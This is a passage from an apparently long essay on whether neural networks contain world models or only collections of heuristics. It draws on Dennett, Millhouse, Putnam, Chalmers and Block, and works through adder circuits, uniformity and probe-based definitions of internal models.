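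Dennett believes some disagreements of this kind have no solution. In another of his examples, Jones and Brown interpret the beliefs of a woman called Ella. Their interpretations mostly agree. Where they differ, sometimes Jones predicts her behaviour correctly and sometimes Brown does, and neither can find anything in the record that would improve their account. According to Dennett, there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs.

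Ladyman and Don Ross have proposed a stricter definition to avoid such ties, quoted in McAllister's *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026): roughly, a pattern is not real if another pattern would support the same predictions with less computation. McAllister objects that this leaves at most one real pattern in any set of data, and that nobody has given a reason to expect only one. Oceanographers, for example, find several patterns in sea surface height and attribute them to different causes, including the Earth's rotation, uneven gravity and the tides.

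### Fodor's demand

Both investigators in the example above predicted what the network would do. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who believed that we think in an inner language, would have wanted to know what was inside the network. For Fodor, beliefs are real only if the pattern in people's behaviour also exists, in a cleaner form, among structures in the brain. Interference, such as lapses in performance, would make the behaviour messier than the underlying pattern. Dennett's six frames were produced this way, by adding noise to a perfect bar code contained in the program.

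Dennett replies that order can result from the combined statistical effect of "very many concrete minutiae", without a clean original. To illustrate this, he made a second set of frames by nearly the reverse process. He began with black dots scattered around five evenly spaced positions, which made blurred bands instead of bars. Then he repeatedly picked a random strip three dots high and gave all three dots the majority colour. The bands gradually turned into bars with fairly sharp edges, although the program never printed ten black dots followed by ten white ones.

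This is close to a bag of heuristics that approximates a model. Each majority decision involves only three dots and may give a dot the wrong colour, but together the decisions produce bars. Researchers described the Othello rules similarly, as individually unreliable but nearly always right when combined.

The two processes produce different errors. In the first set of frames, the edges of the bars are almost always exactly at 10, 20, 30 and so on. In the second, they are more often one dot off, at 9 or 11. Dennett accepts that one can tell the processes apart, but he thinks it can be reasonable to ignore the difference and describe both results as bar code. He is right if all we want is to predict the dots. But the misplaced edges are evidence about the process, so they matter to anyone who wants to know whether a network carries out the correct procedure or approximates it with heuristics.

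Fodor is right that a world model has to be inside the system, so a pattern in behaviour alone can't establish that there is one. But he also wanted the inner structures to be formulae in a language, which is more than a world model requires. Dennett points out that the design of a bird's wing respects the principles of aerodynamics without containing any statement of them. The chess computer in Life would satisfy even Fodor, since its tape holds symbols for the position on the board. Researchers can find out whether a trained network contains anything comparable only by examining its internal activity.

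Some readers of a draft took Dennett to mean that beliefs have no effects of their own. He answers with the example of a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. What the sign means to passers-by predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour or typography does, and for Dennett that is what makes the meaning a cause. We could run the same kind of experiment in Life by removing one glider from a stream that encodes a symbol. This would change the symbol and perhaps the next chess move.

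Ladyman doubts that Life is a good guide to causes. He argues that the cells do not really act on one another, because the underlying system that runs the computation changes their states. He also objects that gliders appear in only one kind of data, the states of the cells, whereas scientists accept an object as real when different kinds of measurement agree on it.

The objection about hidden machinery matters less for neural networks than for physics or biology. A network's units are also numbers that a computer updates, and the dispute is about how those numbers produce the output, regardless of which computer runs them. Ladyman's demand for different kinds of evidence is more useful. Researchers can read a supposed fact about the world from a network's activity, and can change that activity to see whether the output changes accordingly. A claim supported by both tests is stronger than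 a claim supported by only one.

### Dependence on observers

Dennett accepts that observers differ in which patterns they can notice. Expert chess players can recall a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the pieces are placed randomly. If someone rewrote frame B as base-16 digits, hardly anyone would suspect that it contained bars. This raises the worry that a world model, too, might exist only in the researcher's interpretation.

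Gładziejewski argues that the observer's aims and limits affect which of several short descriptions to use, but not whether a description is shorter than the data, which is a mathematical fact. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, makes a similar point about fluids. He writes that there is "nothing pragmatic" about the fact that the motion of atoms approximately contains the equations of fluid flow, because it is a piece of mathematics. Description lengths vary with the programming language, but the difference between two languages is never more than the length of a program that translates between them, which matters little when there is a lot of data.

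McAllister makes a more radical objection. Any data set is the sum of any pattern we choose and a remainder, called noise. Whether the pattern shortens the description of the data depends on the noise as well as on the pattern. If we keep the pattern's cause and change everything else that affects the data, the pattern can stop shortening the description. McAllister concludes that compression can't separate real patterns from bogus ones. He also rejects successful prediction as a criterion, and holds that all patterns have an equal claim to be real.

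Frame F is an example of what McAllister describes. The same program made it from the same bar code, but with so much noise that describing it as a bar code doesn't shorten the description. Dennett accepts the consequence and is unwilling to say that a pattern is there but indiscernible. His test shows whether a description fits some data, but it can miss a cause hidden by noise.

It doesn't follow that all patterns are equal. A randomly chosen arrangement of black and white dots would differ from frame D at about half of the dots and would itself take 900 bits to state, so it saves nothing, whereas bar code saves about 800 bits. Nobody chose the length of the bit map as a limit, so it isn't arbitrary in the way McAllister says any limit on acceptable noise must be. Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, answers critics who invent perverse patterns differently, arguing that the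 bare definition of a pattern was never supposed to decide which examples are worth taking seriously.

### Millhouse's stricter test

To find chess in the Life grid, we need a scheme for interpreting arrangements of gliders as symbols and moves. Dennett's test doesn't take into account how complicated that scheme is. If the scheme can be as complicated as we like, we can read a game of chess into almost anything.

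Millhouse's *Really Real Patterns* (2021) therefore takes the interpretation into account. On this view, a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can compute the interpretation. As the Santa Fe Institute summarises it, the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be. Its example of a spurious pattern comes from a well-known experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with taking another's perspective. They published the result as a warning about how easily scientists read patterns into such data.

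An earlier paper by Millhouse, *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019), adds that an interpretation of a physical system that computes must also be correct for inputs the system did not receive. Among the interpretations that meet this condition, Millhouse prefers the simplest.

The chess computer in Life does well by both standards. One fairly short program could translate its tape into a chess position, reading a glider as 1 and a gap as 0. The same program would work for every move of every game, including games the machine never plays. For a grid of random cells, we would need a list that pairs each state of the grid with a chess position, which would be Dennett's system of proper names applied to interpretation. The list would grow with every move, and we couldn't use it to work out what the grid would have done if White had moved differently.

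Geometry Matters quotes Millhouse as saying that an interpretation stays simple when the physical states that stand for the same thing resemble one another and differ from the states that stand for something else. This gives researchers a guideline when they write a program to read, say, a board position from a network's activity. The simpler the program, the less likely it is that the program worked out the position instead of the network.

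Ordinary computers pose a problem for any strict limit on an interpretation's complexity. A laptop running a chess program certainly plays chess, but its operating system moves data around in memory, so the interpretation has to keep track of where each piece's position is stored. A fairly short program can do this by following the operating system's own records, so the laptop doesn't refute Millhouse. Still, nobody has established how long an interpretation may be before the pattern stops counting as real.

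The test is more useful for comparing two interpretations of the same system. If one investigator says a network has a world model and another says it is a list of heuristics, both have to specify which internal activity stands for what. The longer that specification is, the more it counts against either interpretation.

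## An adding circuit made of logic gates

The chess computer in Life is too large to follow cell by cell, but a circuit that adds two small numbers needs only about twenty parts, and a reader can check them all by hand. People also agree on how to interpret the circuit, since a row of wires that are on or off stands for a binary number. The remaining question is how the circuit gets from its inputs to its answer. People usually disagree about the same question when they ask whether a neural network has a model or a bag of heuristics.

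### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), Marr explained his levels with the example of how a supermarket cash register adds.

At the computational level, we describe what the machine does and why. The cash register adds because addition fits what we expect when we shop. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods shouldn't matter, and paying for them in two piles should cost the same as paying for them in one. At the algorithmic level, we describe how the machine represents numbers and what steps it takes. It might use decimal digits, add the rightmost pair first and carry to the left. At the implementation level, we describe the physical parts, such as toothed wheels or transistors. The same steps may be carried out by different means, such as toothed wheels or a child with a pencil.

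Even when we know what a machine does and what it is made of, there are still several possibilities for the middle level. *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes small neural networks trained to add eight-bit numbers. In one training example the inputs are 01001011 and 11010110, or 75 and 214. The correct output is 00100001, or 33, because the sum of 289 doesn't fit into eight bits and wraps around at 256. The experimenter hoped that the network would learn something like the adding circuit in a computer, but the task didn't require it. A network could also multiply each bit by its place value (128, 64, 32 and so on), add the results in a single unit, and work out the binary digits from the total.

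### Adding 6 and 3

In binary, 6 is 0110 and 3 is 0011. On paper we would add them from right to left, waiting at each place for the carry from the place before. A carry-lookahead adder works out all the carries at once.

Number the places 0 to 3 from the right, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two digits in place i. The circuit first makes two checks at every place:

- The generate bit gᵢ = aᵢ AND bᵢ is 1 if both digits are 1, so that the place produces a carry by itself.
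- The propagate bit pᵢ = aᵢ XOR bᵢ is 1 if exactly one digit is 1, so that the place passes on any carry it receives.

A place receives a carry if some place to its right generates one and every place in between passes it on. If cᵢ is the carry into place i, then

c₁ = g₀

c₂ = g₁ OR (p₁ AND g₀)

c₃ = g₂ OR (p₂ AND g₁) OR (p₂ AND p₁ AND g₀)

c₄ = g₃ OR (p₃ AND g₂) OR (p₃ AND p₂ AND g₁) OR (p₃ AND p₂ AND p₁ AND g₀).

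No carry appears on the right-hand side of any formula, so each carry can be computed without the others. Each digit of the answer is then pᵢ XOR cᵢ, and c₄ is the fifth digit if the sum exceeds 15.

| Place | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Generate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Propagate | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Carry in | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

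Place 1 generates a carry, place 2 passes it on to place 3, and the answer is 1001, or 9. The circuit has 20 gates in four layers. Longer numbers need more gates but no more layers, as long as each gate can have any number of inputs.

Together, the gates correctly add all 256 possible pairs of numbers, but each gate on its own looks like an isolated check. For example, one gate computes p₂ AND g₁, which amounts to the rule "if exactly one number has a 1 in place 2, and both have a 1 in place 1, carry into place 3". This gate is on for only 32 of the pairs, and nothing about it suggests addition.

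In 2024 a commenter on the Othello investigators' report used an adder of this kind to question their conclusion. If the same circuit sat inside a neural network, an investigator would find neurons that perform simple Boolean operations but would see no algorithm. The commenter made a similar point about an ordinary program that uses a few nested loops to check which moves are legal. When the program runs, the processor makes a long series of local checks, and only their order reveals the loops. If a parallel machine made all the checks at once, there would be no order to reveal them.

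### Other circuits from the same gates

A lookup table can also add. It needs an entry for every pair of numbers, which means 256 entries for four-bit numbers and 65,536 for eight-bit numbers. An engineer could build it from the same kinds of gates as the adder, plus some NOT gates. Each pair would get one AND gate that turns on only for that pair, and OR gates would combine their outputs into the digits of the answer.

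We can also leave out part of the adder, so that a carry can travel through at most one place. Then c₃ is just g₂ OR (p₂ AND g₁), and c₄ is g₃ OR (p₃ AND g₂). This shortcut adder has 17 gates. It still gets 6 + 3 right, because that carry travels through only place 2. But 7 + 1 produces a carry in place 0 that has to travel through places 1 and 2, so the shortcut adder loses the carry and gets the sum wrong.

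| | Lookahead adder | Shortcut adder | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 + 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Correct four-bit sums, out of 256 | 256 | 224 | 256 |
| Correct eight-bit sums, out of 65,536 | 65,536 | 42,496 | 65,536 |

The shortcut adder follows a heuristic in the ordinary sense. As the numbers get longer, a carry has more chances to travel too far, so the share of correct sums falls from 87.5 to about 65 per cent.

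The lookahead adder and the table give the same answers, but damage affects them differently. If we cut the wire from g₁ in the adder, the 64 sums (out of 256) in which both numbers have a 1 in place 1 come out 4 too small, so 6 + 3 becomes 5. If we remove the table's gate for 6 and 3, that sum comes out as 0 and the other 255 stay correct. An investigator who can intervene in a circuit can therefore tell the two procedures apart even when their behaviour is identical.

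### Uniformity

Anyone who understands the formula for c₃ can write the one for c₄ or c₆₄. The commenter on the Othello report suggested that this makes the adder an algorithm. Many parallel rules form one algorithm if a short description generates them all, for inputs of every size. Complexity theorists call this property uniformity.

The idea comes from circuit complexity, a field that studies computation as fixed hardware. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of any length takes a whole family of circuits C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on. In principle they need not resemble one another at all. Computational Complexity's *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025) gives the usual extra condition. A family is uniform if there is an easily computable function f with

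f(1ⁿ) = Cₙ,

where 1ⁿ is a row of n ones, which tells the function only how large the circuit's input is.

Without this condition, circuit families can do things that no computer can. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. But a circuit family can solve this problem if Cₙ outputs 1 on every input when the nth program eventually stops, and 0 on every input when it doesn't. Each circuit is as simple as a circuit can be, but no procedure could build the family, because no procedure can determine which circuits should output 1.

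A short description isn't enough to exclude a lookup table, however. "For every a and b, store a + b" is short, and it generates the complete addition table for numbers of any length. Theorists exclude the table by limiting size, normally allowing the number of gates to grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length. To add two 64-bit numbers, the lookahead adder needs 2,270 gates, while the table needs 2¹²⁸ entries. Uniformity is also meant to ensure that constructing a circuit is easier than solving the problem the circuit is for. The adder meets that aim because wiring it only requires counting places, whereas filling in the table requires addition itself.

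A uniform circuit can also be wrong. The rule "a carry travels through at most one place" generates the shortcut adder for every length, just as one sentence about carries generates the exact adder. The charge that a network is a bag of heuristics therefore combines the claim that its rules are unreliable with the claim that no compact procedure generates them. Either can be true without the other, since the shortcut adder is unreliable but has a compact procedure, while the addition table is reliable but stores each case separately.

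Computational Complexity treats trained networks as nonuniform circuits, because their weights come from a long training process done in advance, and a larger network gets a new set. A commenter there points out that one could pedantically call them uniform, since a single program produces them all if its instructions are "given n, train a network of the appropriate size". On this reading every trained network counts as uniform, even one that has memorised its examples, so uniformity would be useless as a test. Requiring f to be easy to compute avoids this problem. Training a large model takes up to 10²⁶ operations, which, as the commenter says, feels like much more work than extending a multiplying circuit to handle longer numbers.

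Another commenter doubts that the concept fits language models at all. In the theory, each input length gets its own circuit, whereas a language model uses one set of weights for many problems and input lengths. But we can still ask whether a particular group of rules inside the model has a short description.

### Tasks of a fixed size

Othello is played on 64 squares, and a network that learns it is trained only on boards of that size. So there is no family of circuits, one for each input size, for a short description to cover. A single finite circuit also passes the formal test trivially, since a program can contain the whole circuit and print it.

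For such tasks, uniformity has to be a matter of degree. We can measure it by comparing the length of the list of rules with the length of the shortest description we can find that generates them, counting any exceptions as part of the description. This applies Dennett's test to the rules inside a network instead of dots on a page.

A circuit that does everything at once needs a copy of each rule for every place where the rule might apply, which is why the adder has four generate gates. So separate parts for separate places are not evidence against uniformity. Uniformity depends on whether the copies match, for example whether a network with a rule for one corner of a board has the same rule one square over.

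A stricter test would be to write the description using half of the rules and then use it to predict the other half. Someone who knew only the formulas for c₁, c₂ and c₃ could predict all four terms of c₄. If a network's remaining rules could not be predicted this way, that would support the "bag of heuristics" view. Researchers could also train networks on boards of several sizes and see whether one description covers them all. If none did, the result would be hard to interpret, because each network might have learned its own compact procedure.

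Sometimes a model's behaviour alone gives a clue to how it works. A shift cipher replaces every letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A model that has learned a separate trick for each shift should do best on the shifts that are common in its training text, above all 13. A model that moves letters one place at a time and sometimes slips should do best when few moves are needed. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, showed both patterns when it worked step by step. It was especially good at shifts of 13, and otherwise did better on shifts that take fewer moves.

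The separate rules that could explain the second pattern, such as turning a into b and b into c, form an algorithm by the test of uniformity, because "replace each letter with the next" generates all of them. This holds even if each rule is a heuristic and the model can chain them only a limited number of times.

### What the level reply leaves unanswered

Everything the level reply establishes about the lookahead adder is also true of the lookup table. Both circuits add, although they consist of gates and no single gate adds. The reply shows why a critic can't conclude from the gates that the adder doesn't add. But it doesn't answer a critic who says "this circuit is a table", because that is a claim about the circuit's procedure, and it may be true even though all circuits consist of gates.

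"Bag of heuristics" is normally a claim about Marr's middle, algorithmic level, and so is the opposing claim that the network computes its output from a model of the domain. The level reply shows that we can't conclude a network has no model just because its parts are local. Whether its procedure is piecemeal remains open, and answering that requires evidence about how the parts work together.

In June 2026, a blogger illustrated the importance of the middle level with a conventional, hand-written chess program. Suppose we have bet money on beating it. Knowing that it plays chess and having its computer in front of us doesn't help us much. It would help to know that the program looks only three moves ahead, because we could then prepare a threat that takes four. If it relied entirely on memorised positions, we could play unusual moves until it reached a position it hadn't stored. A processor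 runs both programs in small local steps, but they have different weaknesses because they follow different procedures.

The blogger was replying to Olivia Guest, Nancy Abigail Nuñez Hernández and Mark Blokpoel, who argued in a 2026 preprint that neural networks are not mysterious, because people designed the units and their connections and know what the networks are for. A single unit does much the same as logistic regression, a standard and well-understood statistical method. Guest and her co-authors ask why understanding one unit should not amount to a mechanistic understanding of thousands. They think the part we don't understand is the data that a network stores in compressed form.

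They are right that a network contains no ingredient beyond its units and connections, and their argument is a useful answer to people who move from "nobody understands these systems" to speculation about machine consciousness. But units in combination can do things that a single unit cannot. Take XOR, which the adder needs at every place. Suppose a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b is on whenever its total input is above zero. To compute XOR, it must be on when either input alone is 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be above zero. It must also be off when both inputs are 0, so b can't be above zero. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and since b is at most zero, w₁ + w₂ + b is above zero as well. The unit is therefore on when both inputs are 1, which is wrong for XOR. Two units and a third that combines them can do it, with f turning negative numbers into zero as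 before:

x XOR y = f(x + y) − 2f(x + y − 1).

Someone can understand every gate in a circuit of thousands and still not know whether the circuit is an adder or a table. The appeal to compressed data raises the same question. The lookahead adder and the shortcut adder could both count as compressed versions of the addition table, but the shortcut adder gets an eighth of the four-bit sums wrong. We have to know how a compressed version works to know which sums it gets wrong.

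### Confusions of levels

Philosophers who object to reductive descriptions of language models also appeal to levels. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Kelly argues that calling these systems pattern matchers is true at the wrong level, because the phrase describes only what training rewards. Kelly compares it to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but does not explain the river's course. Millière and Buckner call a related mistake the deflationary fallacy, which Kelly summarizes as assuming that a system must be described only at a lower level because it can be described there.

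Someone who said that the lookahead adder is "just gates" and therefore doesn't add would commit this fallacy. Calling it a lookup table would be a different mistake, about the circuit's procedure, which examining the wiring would correct. The claim that a neural network is "a bag of heuristics" is also about procedure, and can be checked by examining the network. It is an attempt to describe the middle level, which "it only predicts the next word" and "it only multiplies numbers" leave out.

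Kelly makes an argument about interpretability research in general that bears on such descriptions. Researchers have identified a circuit of 26 attention heads in the small language model GPT-2 Small that works out who receives something in sentences about two people, and have sorted the heads into seven classes by what each contributes. This explains one behaviour well, but Kelly objects that even a full list of such circuits would not explain the whole system, just as a list of parts does not explain an engine. Kelly also thinks that nobody yet has an adequate account of language models at the middle level. If Kelly is right, a long list of heuristics is an unfinished description. It would be evidence for a bag of heuristics only if researchers had looked for an organisation among the rules and found none.

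The boundary between Marr's algorithmic and implementation levels isn't always clear, and people who have used his scheme to sort explanations of language models call the scheme a leaky abstraction. If the adder's algorithm is "carry when a place to the right generates a carry and the places between pass it on", then its gates are the implementation. But the gates might be built from transistors, or from Hofstadter's dominoes, and then the gate diagram is an algorithm that the transistors or dominoes carry out. Similarly, if a neural network's implementation is its processors and memory chips, the trained network with all its weights belongs to the algorithmic level.

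Defenders of the level reply therefore can't just say that critics who list local rules are describing hardware, because the list may already be a very long middle-level description. They need a shorter description of the same steps that still predicts what happens when someone changes the input or damages a part. The critics have to show that no such description exists.

### The claim that heuristics are all there is

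*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a 2024 post, accepts the charge. It proposes that a neural network is only a bag of heuristics, and that this may be all a powerful AI system needs. The post defines a heuristic as "a local, interpretable, and simple function" that the network learned from its training data, such as a Boolean operation or a lookup. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their results.

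Under this definition, a heuristic can be reliable. If a network learned the lookahead adder, every gate would count as a heuristic, so an exact adding procedure would be a bag of heuristics. The post's author accepts such consequences and expects networks to plan and build world models using heuristics. Part of the disagreement with defenders of world models is therefore only about words. A critic such as Mitchell makes a different and stronger claim by calling a network a "bag of heuristics", because she means to exclude a compact procedure.

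The author admits that if the bag of heuristics can be infinitely large, the hypothesis is consistent with anything a future system might do, and calls this its greatest weakness. To make the hypothesis more specific, the author also claims that people will be able to understand the heuristics, probably with the help of AI, and guesses that a single run of a network might involve between a thousand and a million of them.

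A reader replied that understandable parts don't guarantee an understandable whole. A computer made of billions of logic gates is hard to understand, even though each gate is easy to understand. The reader proposed limits that would make the intuition testable, such as each heuristic depending on fewer than five heuristics below it and influencing fewer than five above it.

Limits like these make the hypothesis testable, but this one would sort circuits by their wiring, not by whether they follow the correct procedure. The four-bit lookahead adder is exact, but it fails because p₂ feeds five gates. The inexact shortcut adder passes however long the numbers are, and so does an exact adder that computes its carries one at a time from right to left.

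*The Heuristics Hypothesis* would count explaining a single run of a network as a partial success, even if the explanation didn't predict what the network would do with other inputs. But when the input is 6 and 3, exactly the same gates come on in the lookahead adder and the shortcut adder, so a complete explanation of that sum fits both circuits. We need an input such as 7 and 1 to find out which circuit follows the correct procedure.

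Long lists of heuristics also call for caution because, according to the post itself, simple rules are easier for researchers to find than complicated structures, so we should expect to see more evidence of simple rules whatever a network contains. A search for neurons that respond to particular combinations of digits would find the gate for p₂ AND g₁, but it would miss the rule that a carry travels until some place stops it, because that rule doesn't belong to any single gate.

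## A lookup table and a rock

Unlike the wires of an adder, the units of a trained network have no agreed labels, so anyone who claims to find a model in one must also propose which activations stand for which parts of the domain. If we can choose the labels freely, we can find a computation even in a rock. But we can't avoid the problem by looking only at behaviour, because a lookup table can behave exactly as a model does.

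### Causal roles

The level reply gets much of its support from functionalism, which classifies states by their causal roles, meaning what causes them and what they cause. For example, a thermostat's "too cold" state is whichever state is caused by low temperatures and turns on the heating. It may be a bent strip of metal or a voltage on a chip.

Functionalism implies that a neural network has a world model if its internal states play the right roles. Facts about the domain must cause these states through the input, and the states must cause the output. It doesn't matter which local rules connect the input, states and output.

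*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions for a state to represent a fact. The state has to carry information about the fact, the system has to use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the fact. For example, a thermostat next to an open window can be in the state "too cold" when the room is warm. Since a system can misrepresent the world only if it represents it, an occasional mistake doesn't show that the system lacks a model.

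### Four states of a rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam was an early advocate of functionalism but turned against it. In a 1988 book, he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a rule for which state follows which. A blinking light is an automaton with two states, where ON follows OFF and OFF follows ON.

Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄ be a rock's complete physical states at four successive minutes. Putnam assumes that these are all different, because radiation from the surroundings keeps changing the rock a little. Let ON mean "r₁ or r₃" and OFF mean "r₂ or r₄".

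| Time | State of the rock | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | r₁ | ON |
| 12:01 | r₂ | OFF |
| 12:02 | r₃ | ON |
| 12:03 | r₄ | OFF |

With these labels, the rock goes through the same states as the blinking light. There are 16 ways to label four states with ON and OFF, so we can find any four-step sequence in the same rock. With more labels and more minutes, we could find a run of a chess program.

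The philosopher John Searle made a similar argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program, and that a big enough wall would run every program.

If such labels were enough, every network would have a model of everything, and so would every rock.

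### Inputs that did not occur

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam's labels describe only a single run, while an automaton's rules also cover what would happen under other conditions. If the sun had come out at 12:02, a working light would have kept blinking, but the rock would have been slightly warmer than r₃, in a state that has no label.

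Chalmers shows how to repair Putnam's argument. Suppose the object contains a clock, which goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays in whichever position someone sets. Each dial position then gives a new series of states to label, so there are enough for every state of the automaton, including those that did not occur. Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too simple to be of interest, since an object with a clock and a dial can implement all of them.

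Inputs make the task harder. For example, a lamp might have a button that switches it between OFF and ON, and otherwise stay as it is. In the run below, someone presses the button in the first and third minutes.

| | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button in the minute before | – | pressed | not pressed | pressed |
| Lamp | OFF | ON | ON | OFF |
| Rock | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | r₄ |

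We can again label the rock's states to match the lamp, with OFF for "r₁ or r₄" and ON for "r₂ or r₃". But if someone had also pressed the button in the second minute, the lamp would have been OFF at 12:02. The rock has no connection to the button, so it would still have reached r₃, which we labelled ON. There are eight ways to press or not press the button in three minutes, and the labels are right for only one.

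We can fix even this by scratching the rock every minute, making a long scratch if the button was pressed and a short one if it was not. Every history of the button then leaves a different pattern of scratches, and we can label each pattern with the state the lamp would be in. These labels are right for all eight histories and for every longer one.

Chalmers proves that any object with a dial and a complete record of its inputs carries out every automaton that has the same outputs for the same inputs. He finds this hard to accept, because a device that always outputs 0 would, with such a record, count as testing whether each input is prime and then outputting 0. Likewise, the scratches do not work out whether the lamp is on, because we did that when we chose the labels.

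His solution is to look at machines whose states have parts. The adder, for example, has separate wires for g₁ and p₂. An object that carries out the adder's procedure must have a separate part for each, and changing one of these parts must have the same effect as it would in the adder, so a record of inputs doesn't qualify.

The only false implementations that remain are enormous. In a machine with three parts, each part would have to store the complete previous state of all three, so the machine would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after a hundred steps. To exclude these, Chalmers suggests requiring a "uniform causal mechanism" behind each transition, instead of a long list of unrelated mechanisms. He doesn't develop this requirement, but it resembles the uniformity that distinguishes the adder from the addition table.

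Some philosophers were not satisfied. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends the weaker claim that over a limited time every open system goes through the states of one particular run. Chalmers can accept that. A record of one run doesn't show what a network would do with other inputs, and finding that out is much of the reason for looking for a model.

Searle conceded that a stricter definition of computation, one that required causal relations between a program's states, could probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection was that nothing is a symbol unless somebody treats it as one. Chalmers answers that observers choose which description to test, but they don't determine whether the object satisfies it. Searle's objection would apply to both sides of the dispute about neural networks, because someone who finds heuristics in a network is interpreting its activations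 too.

Chalmers' demand for separate parts is a more practical problem, because trained networks usually spread one fact over many units, and each unit also helps to carry other facts. Chalmers worried that the demand was too strict, because an ordinary computer moves its data around in memory. Anyone who relaxes the demand for networks needs another way to exclude the scratched rock.

### A table for tic-tac-toe

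In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block uses a lookup table to argue that correct behaviour is not enough either. He imagines programmers who list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

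This machine would reply sensibly to anything, including remarks that nobody ever makes. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers did all the thinking. He was writing about intelligence, but the argument applies equally well to models. Identical outputs can come from different procedures, as with the adder and the addition table.

Another of Block's examples doesn't need a table. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other, and repeats each grandmaster's moves against the other. Both opponents face excellent play, but Jones doesn't need to know where the pieces are.

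Nobody could build Block's machine, because there are far too many possible conversations. For the same reason, a network that converses well on any topic cannot be a table of conversations, although it might still use shortcuts that fail in unusual cases. But the tic-tac-toe table of Li and colleagues would fit on any laptop. There are 549,946 possible sequences of moves, counting unfinished games and the empty board, and they lead to 5,478 different positions.

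Suppose X has the centre and the top left corner, and O has the top right and the bottom left. Each player could have taken its two squares in either order, so four sequences lead to this position. The table has a separate entry for each sequence, so a misprint in one leaves the other three correct. A player with a model of the board would reach the same internal state after all four sequences, so an error in that state would affect its next move in every case.

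Functionalists can therefore agree with Block. They never held that behaviour is all that matters, and the table has no internal state that plays the role of that position. But free labelling is a problem here too, because we could give the four entries one common label and say that the table represents the position. The labels wouldn't need a long list, since a short program can work them out by placing X and O in turn. So a preference for short interpretations, like Millhouse's, does not by itself exclude the table.

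### What the mapping must satisfy

Li and colleagues turn these worries into a definition. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera, controlled by a neural network. They divide the network at some layer and draw a diagram like this:

```
 X ---f1---> Z ---f2---> Y
 ^           |
 | a         | g
 |           v
 W ---p----> M
```

W is the world, here the living room, and the function a produces the camera image X. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the image into internal activations Z, and the rest, f₂, turns those into commands for the motors, Y. M is the proposed model, a floor plan with the robot's position on it. The function p simplifies the real room to the floor plan, and g reads the floor plan from the activations. The network contains the model if

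p(w) = g(f₁(a(w)))

for every state w of the room. In other words, we get the same floor plan from the activations as from the room itself. Mathematicians say that such a diagram commutes.

This alone is too easy to satisfy, because we could choose any g and call whatever it returns the model. Li and colleagues therefore require both p and g to come from classes of simple functions specified in advance. The usual choice for g is a linear function, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Researchers normally find g by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact about the world from a network's activations.

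Requiring g to be linear excludes the scratched rock. To read the lamp's state from the scratches, g would have to determine whether the number of long ones is odd. For two scratches this is XOR, which no single unit can compute from a weighted sum.

Li and colleagues add three more conditions. One is that the model is *learned*, meaning that no equally simple function can read it directly from the input. Suppose a network's input is a record of a tic-tac-toe game, with a separate number for every combination of turn and square. The number is 1 if a player took that square in that turn and 0 otherwise. X moves in the odd turns, so adding a square's numbers for turns 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 gives 1 if X is there and 0 if not. This sum is a linear function of the input, so if a linear probe found the board in the activations, we would learn only that the network had kept the information.

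The same doubt applies to reports that language models contain linear maps of places and dates. Counts of which words occur together already have a rough linear structure of this kind, and Li and colleagues think more work is needed to show that the models learned it.

A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can read it from the program's output. If a program's task is to print the board, as the tic-tac-toe table's is, finding the board inside the program is hardly surprising.

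A model is *causal* if the rest of the network uses it. Activations can contain a perfect floor plan that no later layer depends on. Li and colleagues express the condition as

h(f₂(z)) = q(g(z)),

where z is the network's internal state, h picks out some aspect of the output, and q predicts that aspect from the model alone. Their example is a network that OpenAI researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The activation of one unit showed whether a review was positive or negative. When the researchers fixed it at one, the network wrote positive text, and when they fixed it at zero, negative text. The unit does not determine the next letter, so it is a causal model of only one aspect of the output.

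### Interchange interventions

A model with several parts needs a more detailed test, since each part must have its own effect. Researchers often use causal abstraction for this. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing something in the network always has the effect that the corresponding change has in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues write this as

τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i)).

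L is the low-level system, here the network, and H is the high-level algorithm. For an intervention i on the network, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's states.

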